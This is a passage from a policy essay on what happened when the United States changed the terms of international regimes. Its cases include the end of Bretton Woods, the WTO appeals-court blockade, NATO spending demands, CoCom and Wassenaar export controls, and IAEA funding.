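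Export-control groups usually decide by consensus, as CoCom did, which gives the United States a reason to stay and use its veto. Its withdrawals from institutions where it had little control are therefore a poor guide to how such groups will fare. Heinkelmann-Wild suggests that future research also cover governments that stay in an institution but block it or break its rules, as the United States has done in the World Trade Organization.

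## What happened when the United States stayed in and changed the terms?

The United States has changed the terms of three major regimes without giving up its power or its membership. In 1971 it stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold. Since 2016 it has blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals court, and in 2025 it began making separate tariff deals with the organisation's members. In NATO, it has increasingly tied its protection to what its allies spend on defence. Three cases are too few for the kind of statistical test Heinkelmann-Wild ran on withdrawals, but they are much closer to transactional bargaining than withdrawals are.

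### The end of gold, 1971

In 1944, the Allied governments agreed at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to rebuild the world's monetary system. They fixed the major currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. The system gave other countries stable exchange rates and made the dollar the currency they held in reserve. The promise constrained Washington, because central banks that thought it was issuing too many dollars could exchange them for gold.

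This limit had weakened well before 1971. Until March 1968, a group of governments traded gold in London to hold the market price at $35 an ounce. After they stopped, private buyers paid a free-market price, while central banks could still buy from the US Treasury at $35. *The End of Bretton Woods & the Race to the Bottom, 1971*, an account by the gold dealer BullionStar, points out that a central bank could then sell that gold at $40.

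On 15 August 1971, with inflation rising and a run on American gold looming, President Nixon ended the exchange of dollars for gold. He did not consult other leaders, according to *The Dissolution of the Bretton Woods System*, a study of his White House tapes. He also announced a 10 per cent surcharge on imports. His administration wanted other countries to raise the value of their currencies, which would make American exports cheaper, and could offer to remove the surcharge in return.

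The other countries agreed within about four months. In December 1971, ten leading industrial countries met at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington and settled on new exchange rates. The United States raised the official price of gold to $38, which devalued the dollar by about 8 per cent, and several other governments raised the value of their currencies. The United States dropped the surcharge but did not resume selling gold.

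The bargaining succeeded, but the new rates lasted only fourteen months. The Economic History Society's *Ending Bretton Woods* describes how American inflation and the payments deficit grew. Trading partners had to keep buying dollars to hold their exchange rates, which expanded their own money supplies and pushed up their prices. The United States devalued again on 12 February 1973. European governments closed their currency markets on 1 March, and when the markets reopened two weeks later, exchange rates floated.

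The Smithsonian terms were one-sided, which probably made them collapse sooner. In 1972 a foreign central bank had to buy as many dollars as it took to hold the new rate, and it could no longer exchange them for gold. In Clayton and colleagues' model, this means the United States had removed the cap on its own demands. Nixon also opposed restraining the money supply, so his partners had little reason to expect the burden to ease.

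Hard bargaining was only one cause of the collapse of fixed rates. *Britain, Nixon and the End of Bretton Woods* attributes the system's last troubles to American inflation as well as to a decline in monetary cooperation. An administration that bargained less harshly would still have had the inflation, and fixed rates might have failed a few years later anyway.

The International Monetary Fund, which had overseen the fixed rates, continued after they ended. Its members amended its charter in 1978 to let each country choose its own exchange-rate arrangements, and in the 1980s the Fund's main work became lending to countries that couldn't pay their debts. Several European governments went on fixing their currencies to one another, an early step towards the euro.

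### A court without judges

The United States did more than any other country to create the WTO's system for settling disputes. Under the rules that took effect in 1995, a member could bring a case against another, and the loser could appeal to a standing Appellate Body but could no longer veto the result. In return, members gave up the right to decide on their own who had broken the rules and how to punish them.

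The origins of this system support the case for hard bargaining. Washington had earlier retaliated unilaterally against foreign trade barriers, breaking the spirit of the rules and sometimes the letter. Pelc writes in *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?* that this unilateralism helped bring about the 1995 system, and that some scholars have called it "justified disobedience" because nothing else would have broken the deadlock.

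The blockade of the Appellate Body began in 2016, when the Obama administration refused to reappoint a South Korean judge, Seung Wha Chang. The first Trump administration blocked every later appointment, and by 10 December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear a case. A government that loses at the first stage can now prevent a final ruling by appealing "into the void", to a body that can't hear the appeal. By 2023 governments had filed 18 such appeals, including eight by the United States.

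The Biden administration kept up the blockade, which supports the argument in Heinkelmann-Wild and Schütte (2025). *Bound to Retreat?* traces American disengagement from both the WTO and NATO to causes older than Trump, including the loss of American control over multilateral institutions and growing scepticism among voters. Other governments would therefore be unwise to assume that the next president will restore the old terms.

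Washington was much clearer about its complaints than about the terms it would accept. In February 2020, two months after the court stopped working, the US Trade Representative published a 174-page report accusing the judges of inventing obligations and missing deadlines. Pelc dates the first explicit American demands to January 2023. For most of the dispute, then, the other members could not simply have agreed to American terms.

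In 2020 a group led by the European Union responded by setting up a substitute for the WTO's appeals process, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). WTO rules already contained a little-used article that lets two members settle a dispute by arbitration. MPIA members promise to use it for appeals, under an agreed procedure that closely copies the old appeals process. The award binds both sides without a vote of the whole membership, so the United States can't block it.

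The founders also met some of the American objections, although the United States was not joining. They limited the length of submissions and awards, tightened deadlines, and dropped an early provision giving awards something like the force of precedent. American officials still called the result an "ersatz Appellate Body". They objected to the WTO paying the arbitrators, but did not press the point in the WTO's budget committee as hard as they could have. This tolerance matters because the United States has defeated another European workaround. When the EU created a payments channel to keep up trade with Iran, European banks stayed away for fear of provoking Washington.

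The EU also changed its own law so that it could retaliate against a country outside the MPIA that appealed an EU case into the void. Pelc thinks such retaliation would almost certainly break WTO rules, and compares it with the earlier American practice. The EU has itself appealed into the void, in a case that Russia brought. An alternative leader may also need to use coercion, at least against countries that stay outside.

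A proposal to restart appointments to the old court had 121 sponsors, but only 17 countries signed the January 2020 statement announcing its substitute, the MPIA, and some of those then stayed out. Pelc compared 132 WTO members to see who joined. Countries that faced many harmful trade measures from MPIA members were considerably more likely to join, while a country's distance from the United States in UN votes made no clear difference. Members seem to have joined for the chance to bring cases, not to oppose Washington.

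The arrangement has since grown. When Vietnam joined in October 2025, the arrangement had 58 members that accounted for 59.5 per cent of world trade, according to Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025). The WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), the participants' ministerial statement of March 2026, lists 34 names, or 61 members once the EU's 27 states are added. But the arrangement covers a dispute only if both parties are members. If members traded with all countries in proportion to each country's share of world trade, only about 35 per cent of world trade would be between two members.

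The MPIA has handled few cases relative to the share of trade it covers. By 2023, the parties had agreed to use the procedure in all 11 disputes that had reached a panel, but only one had led to an award. Aceris Law, a law firm, reported a second award in July 2025. A court can also work by deterring violations, and Pelc found that members imposed fewer harmful measures on one another after the arrangement began, and that this effect grew over time. This is encouraging, but his data stop in 2022, and the countries that joined may already have been more inclined to treat each other well.

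### Tariffs negotiated country by country

The MPIA does not help its members against American tariffs, because the United States has not joined. After President Trump announced new duties on nearly every country in April 2025, most governments negotiated. Britain reached the first deal in May and accepted a 10 per cent tariff on most goods. In July, Japan and the European Union accepted 15 per cent. Japan promised $550 billion of investment in the United States, while the EU promised to buy $750 billion of American energy and to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods.

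These deals depart from the WTO's most basic rule, that a member should charge all other members the same tariff on a given product. The EU and Japan could have brought complaints, but the United States could have blocked any ruling by appealing it to a court that no longer functions. The loss of the court therefore made the deals easier to impose, and both governments accepted higher American tariffs without retaliating. A government that judges trade policy by the concessions it wins would consider this a considerable victory.

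The partners' gains from their concessions are less certain. Once the American government had revoked the emergency tariffs in February 2026, a partner that had made concessions for a lower rate could reasonably ask what it was still getting in return, while Washington could threaten new duties under other laws. Neither side can take a broken promise to a neutral court.

The WTO still meets, and most of its members continue to apply its tariff rules to one another. Its ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 to discuss reform. Lari-Williams (2026) writes in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* that the ministers reduced the repair of dispute settlement to a "footnote".

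### More money for NATO

American complaints about allied spending are nearly as old as NATO. According to The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of the American commitment in 1953 unless Europe became more self-reliant. President Kennedy later threatened to withdraw troops from West Germany to get compensation for the cost of keeping them there. Allied defence ministers agreed on a guideline of 2 per cent of GDP in 2006, and heads of government adopted it in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. Only three members spent that much in 2014.

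At The Hague in June 2025, the NATO allies accepted Trump's demand that they spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and security by 2035, though Spain negotiated an exemption. Of this, 3.5 per cent is for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and up to 1.5 per cent can go on related spending, such as protecting networks and infrastructure. Each government must submit an annual plan, and the allies will review the target in 2029.

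The table shows core defence spending by the European allies and Canada, adjusted for inflation. The figures up to 2024 come from NATO (2025). The later ones come from NATO (2026) and *Defence Spending* (2026), an analysis of NATO's July 2026 data by the Estonian think tank ICDS. NATO's totals include Finland only from 2023 and Sweden only from 2024. This exaggerates growth in those years, so one column corrects for it.

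| Year | Spending, billions of 2021 dollars | Growth as reported | Growth with membership held constant | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 372 | 4% | 4% | 1.6% |
| 2023 | 407 | 9% | 8% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 482 | 19% | 16% | 2.0% |
| 2025 | 571 | 19% | 19% | 2.3% |
| 2026 (estimate) | 634 | 11% | 11% | 2.5% |

The European allies and Canada have greatly increased their spending. They provided 30 per cent of NATO's total in 2021 and should provide 43 per cent in 2026. NATO first estimated that every ally with armed forces would reach 2 per cent of GDP in 2025, but the revised data show that Czechia, Slovenia and Albania missed it. Only Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece expect to reach 3.5 per cent in 2026.

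### Russia or Washington?

Russia explains much of the timing of the rise in allied defence spending. By the figures in CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), spending by the European allies and Canada rose 33 per cent in the eight years to 2022, then 54 per cent in the three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. With Finland and Sweden counted throughout, about two-fifths of the increase between 2022 and 2026 came by the end of 2024, before Trump returned to office.

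Russia is also a large part of the reason some countries spend more than others. The Insider's *Европа стремительно наращивает оборонные бюджеты, а страны Балтии обогнали США*, a Russian-language report on the July 2026 data, puts the growth in defence spending since 2014 at 777 per cent in Lithuania and 536 per cent in Latvia, compared with 42 per cent in Britain and 39 per cent in France.

American pressure is easier to see among the allies that had been spending least. In 2024, Belgium, Canada, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain each spent less than 1.6 per cent of GDP on defence. None of them has a land border with Russia. NATO's 2025 tables show their combined spending rising by 16 per cent between 2022 and 2024. They planned a 40 per cent increase for 2025 alone, and all seven planned to spend between 2.00 and 2.02 per cent of GDP that year.

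Spain was still as far from Russia as before. Governments trying to satisfy a demand for 2 per cent would settle on almost the same number, which would be unlikely if they were responding only to a military threat. Some of the increase may be accounting, since NATO does not explain how each country reached its level, and Slovenia ended up spending only 1.57 per cent, but the pattern is still hard to explain without American pressure.

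Russia probably caused most of the surge in spending, while Washington raised the minimum and obtained the 5 per cent target. Jim Townsend, a former Pentagon official, also credited both when he spoke to Fox News. A defence institute went further in a report quoted by Stars and Stripes (2026), attributing "much of the recent increases" to American pressure. The target has not yet sped up spending growth, which slowed in 2026, the first full year after the Hague summit.

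The two causes also reinforce each other. Members fear an American withdrawal mainly because of Russia, and they fear Russia more if America might leave. This kind of pressure would probably achieve much less in a regime whose members had no dangerous neighbour.

### Threats, insults and reassurance

Research on earlier pressure offers less support for Trump's methods than the recent spending totals do. In *Transatlantic Shakedown*, Becker, Kreps and colleagues (2024) compared presidents' public statements about allies' spending with what the allies then spent. They found that negative language was at best ineffective and might reduce contributions in the long run. But their study predates the Hague summit, and criticising an ally is different from threatening to leave it undefended.

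Blankenship (2025) distinguishes two stronger methods in *Achieving Burden-Sharing*. Under retrenchment, the United States reduces what it will provide, for example by withdrawing troops. Under conditionality, it threatens to abandon allies unless they spend more. Lawfare's *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma in U.S. Alliances* argues for conditionality, expecting it to be less likely to embolden adversaries or drive allies to acquire nuclear weapons. But conditionality also requires Washington to reassure allies that it will defend them if they contribute.

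The administration has been much better at threatening allies than at reassuring them. Anadolu's *NATO defense spending* reports that in March 2026, after a year of record increases in allied defence spending, Trump called the allies "cowards" for declining to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz during the war with Iran. In June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that America's "annual NATO dues" would depend on other countries meeting their spending targets. If he meant the American share of NATO's common budget, that was under €700 million in 2025, a tiny amount compared with American defence spending of about $850 billion. But withholding it would also penalise allies such as Poland, which has already passed the target for core defence.

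Even if the pressure works, it can also reduce American influence, because an ally that can defend itself can more easily refuse what Washington wants (Blankenship 2024). Higher spending might mean that allies are paying to keep the United States in NATO or that they are preparing to manage without it, and the totals look the same in both cases. Around 40 per cent of European governments' equipment spending still goes to suppliers outside the EU, according to an Oxford Economics report cited by Euronews (2026), so they have not yet gone far towards independence.

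### What survives a change of terms

The rule, the organisation and the contributions fared differently in each case.

| Regime | Rule that limited the United States | Organisation | Partners' contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bretton Woods | Ended in 1971 | The IMF took on other work | Governments supported the new exchange rates until 1973, then stopped |
| WTO | No longer enforceable, since the United States can appeal into the void | Still works, and serves the substitute court | MPIA members keep binding appeals among themselves; many also made concessions to Washington |
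| NATO | Article 5 unchanged, but Washington attaches conditions to it | Still works | Rising fast |

The organisation survived every time, so its survival is a poor measure of how well the regime is working. An organisation costs little compared with the policies it oversees, and its staff can usually find new work for it to do. The rule that limited the United States held up worst, as one would expect, since the purpose of repricing is to escape such a limit or demand something in return for accepting it. Other members can keep a similar rule among themselves, as MPIA members have done, but it won't protect them from the United States.

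Contributions lasted when the partners had their own reasons to make them. A central bank that bought unwanted dollars in 1972 got inflation at home and an asset it could no longer exchange for gold, whereas a government that buys air defences in 2026 owns them whatever Washington decides. NATO is good evidence that pressure can raise contributions, but the demand was unusually easy to accept because the spending also improved each ally's outside option. The direct payments to Washington that Miran suggested would not improve that option, and neither would a demand that allies give up sales to a large customer.

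## How did the Cold War export-control coalition hold, and why did it end?

From 1950 to 1994, the United States asked its allies to give up sales to some of their nearest customers. The allies kept CoCom, the committee that coordinated the export controls, going throughout that period, most of that time after large-scale American aid had ended. They may have done so because Washington could punish them or because they supported the controls. Their reason matters now because a transactional United States can still punish its allies but can rely less on their agreement.

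### A committee with no treaty

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress, reports that CoCom's founders may never have put their agreement in writing. The committee began work in January 1950 with seven members and had 15 by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. Its proceedings were secret. Publicity might have forced some governments to leave, because their voters would have objected or because the controls conflicted with their own laws.

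The members shared a military reason for taking part. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), NATO decided in the early 1950s to rely on better technology as a "force multiplier" against its adversaries. That meant keeping the technology from them, including civilian goods with military uses (dual-use goods).

CoCom had separate lists for weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about industrial goods, such as computers and jet engines. They embargoed some of these, limited the quantity of others, and only monitored how buyers used the rest. The committee could not penalise a government that failed to enforce the lists at home.

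A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed an exception, which every member had to approve. Between 1974 and 1977 the committee considered 5,322 requests and refused 101. None of the refused requests was American, although the United States submitted 42 per cent of the total. In 1977 the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed. It seems to have applied the rules to everyone but itself, though it also screened its exporters against a longer national list before sending their requests to Paris.

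A government could also declare that its national interest required a sale and go ahead without the committee's approval. A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that members had done this only about 12 times in 30 years. Members more often kept a difficult sale away from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

### Aid and the length of the list

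In 1951 Congress passed the Battle Act, which threatened to end American aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc. The president could waive the penalty, and no country ever lost its aid. The threat may have deterred such sales, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that American officials also approved exceptions in CoCom, partly to avoid having to punish allies under the act.

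The table compares American aid with the trade that Western Europe stood to lose. The researchers Cupitt and McIntyre estimated the counts of embargoed items from national lists and interviews.

| Year | American aid to Western Europe | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe | Items under embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | $6.3 billion | $1.8 billion | 86 (November) |
| 1951 | $2.9 billion | $1.8 billion | 270 (November) |
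| 1952 | $2.4 billion | $1.7 billion | 285 (January) |
| 1954 | $2.9 billion | $2.0 billion | 170 (August) |

The length of the allies' embargo list followed the Korean War much more closely than it followed American aid. The list tripled while aid fell by more than half. The war began in June 1950, and the list was already close to its maximum a few weeks after the Battle Act became law. Members cut it by more than a third between March and August 1954, the year after the armistice, although they were still receiving more in aid than their whole trade with the East was worth. The comparison is imperfect, because the counts are rough (one entry can cover far more than another) and Congress had threatened to cut aid before the Battle Act.

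American technology gave Washington another, more lasting source of leverage. Under American law, a French company that had bought a controlled American component needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to resell it. According to the National Academies, CoCom's other members had always opposed such extraterritorial control, in which a state claims to regulate goods that have already left its territory. It was most effective for computers, for which the United States was often the preferred or only supplier. Computers made up 63 per cent of approved exceptions by value in 1977.

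Washington also made concessions, accepting a shorter list in 1954 and another cut, to 118 items, in 1958. Its own list remained longer than CoCom's, so American companies lost some orders that European companies could take.

### Britain drops the China list

During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a second committee to apply stricter controls to China than to the Soviet Union. After the war, the difference was hard to defend because China could get many of the same goods through Moscow. Britain, which also had Hong Kong's trade to consider, pressed for a single standard. When talks with Washington failed in May 1957, Britain announced that it would control exports to China only as strictly as exports to the Soviet Union. Most other members soon did the same.

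The United States kept its own embargo on China until the early 1970s, but it did not punish Britain for abandoning the coalition's stricter rule on trade with China. The rule disappeared, but the coalition kept its members and its main control lists. If Washington had insisted on obedience, it might have had to choose between enforcing a rule that few allies wanted and keeping the controls on the Soviet Union that they did want.

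### Pipes, turbines and an American retreat

The United States next tried to stop the Soviet Union from completing an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. In November 1962 it obtained an embargo on large steel pipe through NATO, because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany gave in to American pressure and made its companies cancel signed contracts. Britain ignored the embargo, and Italy and Japan also kept selling pipe. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pipeline was finished only a year late and that the Soviet Union had expanded its own pipe production in response. Many Europeans suspected the real aim was to protect American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil.

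In the early 1980s a much larger dispute arose over a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. According to the National Academies, Washington had persuaded the other CoCom members to stop allowing exceptions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. But West Germany, France and Italy wanted the gas, and their companies wanted the orders for turbines and compressors. The Reagan administration thought the pipeline would earn Moscow foreign currency and make Europe dependent on Soviet gas.

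After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that used American technology under licence. Many of the turbines for the Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe depended on a General Electric design, so the extended ban covered contracts that European companies had already signed. CoCom had not agreed to embargo this equipment.

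The European governments told their companies to deliver anyway. France ordered a subsidiary of the American company Dresser to ship its compressors, and Britain used a 1980 law to forbid British companies to comply with the American sanctions. Even Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally in Europe, objected to his interference with existing contracts. Washington barred several of the companies from receiving American goods and technology, but it could not stop the project without a prolonged fight against its main allies. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November. He said that in return the allies had agreed to study stricter controls on trade with the East, but the French government promptly said it had not joined the agreement. Siberian gas began to reach Western Europe through the pipeline in 1984.

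The dispute is the main historical reason to doubt that a dominant state can make allies follow a control they have rejected. But it is only one case, and the Europeans were defending a large energy project with broad support at home. A government might give up a single machine order more easily. The MATCH Act, a recent bill in Congress, would revive the threat of extraterritorial controls on chipmaking equipment.

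### The sale of the milling machines

A few years later, Washington put heavy pressure on Japan and Norway over a different kind of breach, and this time it got most of what it wanted. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape ship propellers very precisely. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the electronic controls. The companies disguised the machines as simpler models to obtain export licences.

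An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, but the Japanese authorities accepted Toshiba Machine's denial. The affair became public in 1987. American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet Union build quieter submarines, which are harder to track. How much the machines helped is uncertain, because Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived.

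Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio on the lawn of the Capitol. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and a Japanese court gave two executives of its subsidiary, Toshiba Machine, suspended prison sentences. Japan lengthened the maximum sentence for illegal exports and hired more licensing staff, and Norway also tightened its controls. In 1988 Congress imposed three-year bans on imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm and on federal contracts with their parent companies. The Senate had voted for a much broader ban on Toshiba's products, but American companies that depended on its components lobbied against it, which fits Frieden's objection that exporters and importers limit a government's threats.

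The affair also led CoCom to reform. At a high-level meeting in Versailles in January 1988, the members agreed to shorten the industrial list and enforce the remaining controls more strictly. Washington gave up some controls that its allies considered pointless and got better enforcement of the ones they accepted.

### Coercion or consent?

American pressure succeeded over the milling machines and failed over the gas pipeline, although Washington was angry and powerful both times. The clearest difference is that the machine sale broke a rule Japan and Norway had already accepted and written into their own law. Their governments could punish the companies without conceding that Washington had a right to make rules for them. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, the United States was trying to impose a new rule on governments that had considered and rejected it.

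The strongest evidence for coercion comes from West Germany, which relied heavily on American protection. It cancelled the pipe contracts, and in 1976 it abandoned a plan to build a nuclear power plant at Kaliningrad after the United States and Britain objected in CoCom. West Germany imported enriched uranium from the United States and feared losing the supply. The official reason was a disagreement with Moscow about electricity for West Berlin, so the American role in ending the project is likely but unproven.

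Pressure may also have worked without leaving a record, because a government that expected American retaliation would not have proposed a sale. The small number of open breaches therefore does not prove that members complied willingly.

But CoCom lasted for decades after American aid had lost its importance. West German, French and Japanese officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that they would restrict military exports even without the committee. When asked whether its disappearance would change much, people in Europe and Japan generally answered "yes, but not much". Exporters and their governments had an interest in saying so. Still, they expected looser controls mainly on dual-use goods, which suggests that the allies controlled weapons exports willingly and that American influence accounted for much of the rest of the controls.

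*CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (Mastanduno 1990) ranked trade with the East among the most divisive issues in the alliance and found that American officials usually wanted broader controls than their allies did. A common enemy did not automatically produce cooperation on the disputed goods, and *Economic Containment*, Mastanduno's history of the Western controls, examined how the members achieved it. The disputes suggest that Washington did best when it kept the common list close to what its partners would accept and concentrated on enforcement.

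CoCom's history is less informative about what happens when the leading state itself wants to sell. The closest parallel is the 1970s, when the United States came to request more exceptions than any other member. Its partners complained of hypocrisy but approved the requests, partly because the same procedure allowed their own companies to sell. The parallel is limited because Washington was not charging Moscow a fee or offering to relax a control in exchange for an unrelated concession.

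Even so, unpredictable decisions did some damage. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass, and in April 1979 he reversed the policy. French officials were among the critics of the original refusal, even though a French company eventually got the contract. West German officials said that licensing decisions should not depend on the current state of human rights in the Soviet Union. They wanted criteria they could understand in advance, which a government gives up when it bargains over each licence.

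### Why the members closed it

CoCom ended because its members had lost their common enemy. American decline had little to do with it, since US power was near its peak in the early 1990s. *CoCom* (1991), a law article, describes how most of Europe's communist governments collapsed while the Soviet Union moved more cautiously towards reform. CoCom's members cut the industrial list heavily in 1990 and 1991 but kept the committee. After the Soviet Union broke up, they were giving aid to Russia while still treating it as a target of export controls.

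According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, representatives of all 17 members agreed in The Hague on 16 November 1993 to end CoCom. It closed on 31 March 1994, and the members kept applying its control lists nationally until they had a successor. CoCom ended while American power was growing, contrary to what one would expect from Krasner's and Gilpin's arguments. But it is hard to call its end a failure, because the threat it was meant to counter had largely disappeared.

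According to the Arms Control Association's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (1997), a group of 28 countries agreed on principles for the Cold War coalition's successor in September 1995, and the founding document followed in July 1996. Russia was among the founders. The arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods but does not name a target. The Arms Control Association explains that members exchange export information voluntarily and can't veto one another's sales.

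A CoCom member could normally stop another member's sale of an embargoed item by objecting to it. In Wassenaar, a member's objection can keep an item off the common control list, but it cannot stop another member from selling an item already on the list. This suits a group that includes former adversaries, but it makes the regime much weaker against a determined seller. Wassenaar also has no inspectors, which limits its value as a precedent for proposals to restrict the computing power used to train AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), one such proposal, cites Wassenaar as one model.

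### Getting round Russia's veto

Wassenaar's weakness became obvious after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia remained a member and used its veto to keep several emerging technologies off the control lists. The European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour for making it hard to reach agreement in the control regimes.

The export-control regimes have continued their routine work. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reported that the 42 members had updated control-list entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, and had removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that were no longer militarily important. They planned to mark the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary at a meeting in December 2026. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found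 no serious effort to dismantle any of the regimes.

The more important additions now come from smaller groups of countries. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists seven EU countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, that adopted national controls on emerging technologies. The controls differed in wording and coverage, so a company could face different rules in neighbouring countries.

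The EU then found a way to make these controls uniform. Its law lets the Commission add items to the EU control list when member states have committed to controlling them under the international regimes. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, including in their capacity as Wassenaar members. They used their membership as the legal ground for controls that Wassenaar had not adopted. The resulting EU list covered quantum computers and very powerful chips.

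The EU extended these controls on 20 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the 2025 list already covered chips with a total processing performance, a measure of peak computing power, of at least 6,000. The new list adds data-centre chips rated between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the relevant chip area in square millimetres, so a chip rated at 2,400 would need a licence if that area were 400 square millimetres, but not if it were 500. The list also adds several kinds of equipment for making advanced chips.

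The changes that all of Wassenaar's members could agree on mostly loosened controls. The new EU list relaxes the thresholds for many industrial lasers and controls rechargeable battery cells only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350. But the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items and does not include Russia, agreed on a stricter rule for machines that build DNA.

Britain adopted entries similar to the EU's first additions in December 2025, as EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) reported. Norway also bases its controls on the EU list, according to Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026). Britain, Norway and the EU countries in Wassenaar make up 28 of its 42 members. For new technologies, Wassenaar therefore increasingly resembles a regime kept going by others, while the organisation itself still maintains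 the older lists.

The same European procedure could bypass an American veto, since it doesn't need Washington's approval. But it applies only to exports from the countries that adopt it. If the United States decided to sell a controlled American chip, the Europeans could not block the sale or replace the American control with their own. According to SIPRI, a shift in American policy already made Western governments' arms embargoes on Russia less coordinated in 2025.

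## Can inspection and verification continue when their main sponsor bargains over them?

Export controls work if suppliers refuse to sell, but inspection also needs the cooperation of the country under suspicion, which has to let foreigners into some of its most sensitive buildings. A dominant state can help obtain that cooperation with rewards and threats. If the dominant state later changes the terms, the inspected country may stop cooperating, and the other sponsors may have little to offer it.

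### What inspectors need

Verification needs legal access, money, intelligence, inspectors with instruments, and a consequence for cheating. Seals and cameras let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keep track of nuclear material between visits without measuring it all again. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. If there is a gap, inspectors can restore continuity only by measuring the material again.

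The usual safeguards agreement mainly covers material that a state has declared. An optional agreement, the Additional Protocol, lets inspectors visit other places at short notice, but they need some idea of where to look. In 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors saw American satellite photographs of suspected waste sites in North Korea and demanded an inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 35-member Board can report such a breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind every country.

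| Part of verification | What the United States supplies to the IAEA | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal access | Rewards for states that admit inspectors and pressure on those that don't | Other governments' rewards, if the inspected state values them enough |
| Inspectors and instruments | Training at its weapons laboratories, equipment and research | Other advanced members, given time |
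| Money | About a quarter of the regular budget, plus voluntary contributions | Other members, if they agree to pay more |
| Intelligence | Satellite images and secret information | Commercial satellites and other countries' services, in part |
| Consequence | A Security Council vote, financial sanctions and military force | Other powers' sanctions, which do less damage |

The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) put the 2026 budget at about €439 million, counting a dollar as equal to a euro. About €172 million of this was for nuclear verification. The proposed base rate for the largest payer, the United States, was 25 per cent. The United States also has the highest rate on the UN scale from which the IAEA derives its own, as The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026) reports.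 The American bill for 2026 was therefore about €110 million. By the same formula, China owed about 19 per cent of the budget.

The Trump administration demanded sweeping reforms in exchange for continued support of the UN and paid it nothing in 2025, according to Amiri and Lee (2026) in *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*. The IAEA has also run short of cash. The European Union warned in June that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August (*EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA*, 2026). More than half the agency's members had not yet paid, including some of those with the largest bills.

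Not all of this was bargaining. The United States has long paid international dues late in the year because of its budget calendar, and China has also been paying late. But in October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described reported American limits on funding for two non-proliferation agencies, although the State Department had said that both directly advanced national security.

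A large contributor can withhold a large sum before it faces any penalty. The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) explains that IAEA members lose their vote only when they are more than two years in arrears. The essay also warns that the agency increasingly relies on voluntary contributions, which can give donors too much influence over its work.

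The other members have mostly not offered to fill the gap. EU countries had all paid in full by November 2025, according to the *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). They also supported a larger cash reserve, equal to one-twelfth of the regular budget, in the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*. On the 2026 figures, that reserve would cover one month of spending, but an unpaid American contribution would leave a three-month gap. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* quotes Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, as saying he saw none of the UN's other main contributors offering to pay America's share. Grossi had reason not to offend Washington because he was running for UN secretary-general, but his observation seems fair.

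### Iran keeps its side for a year

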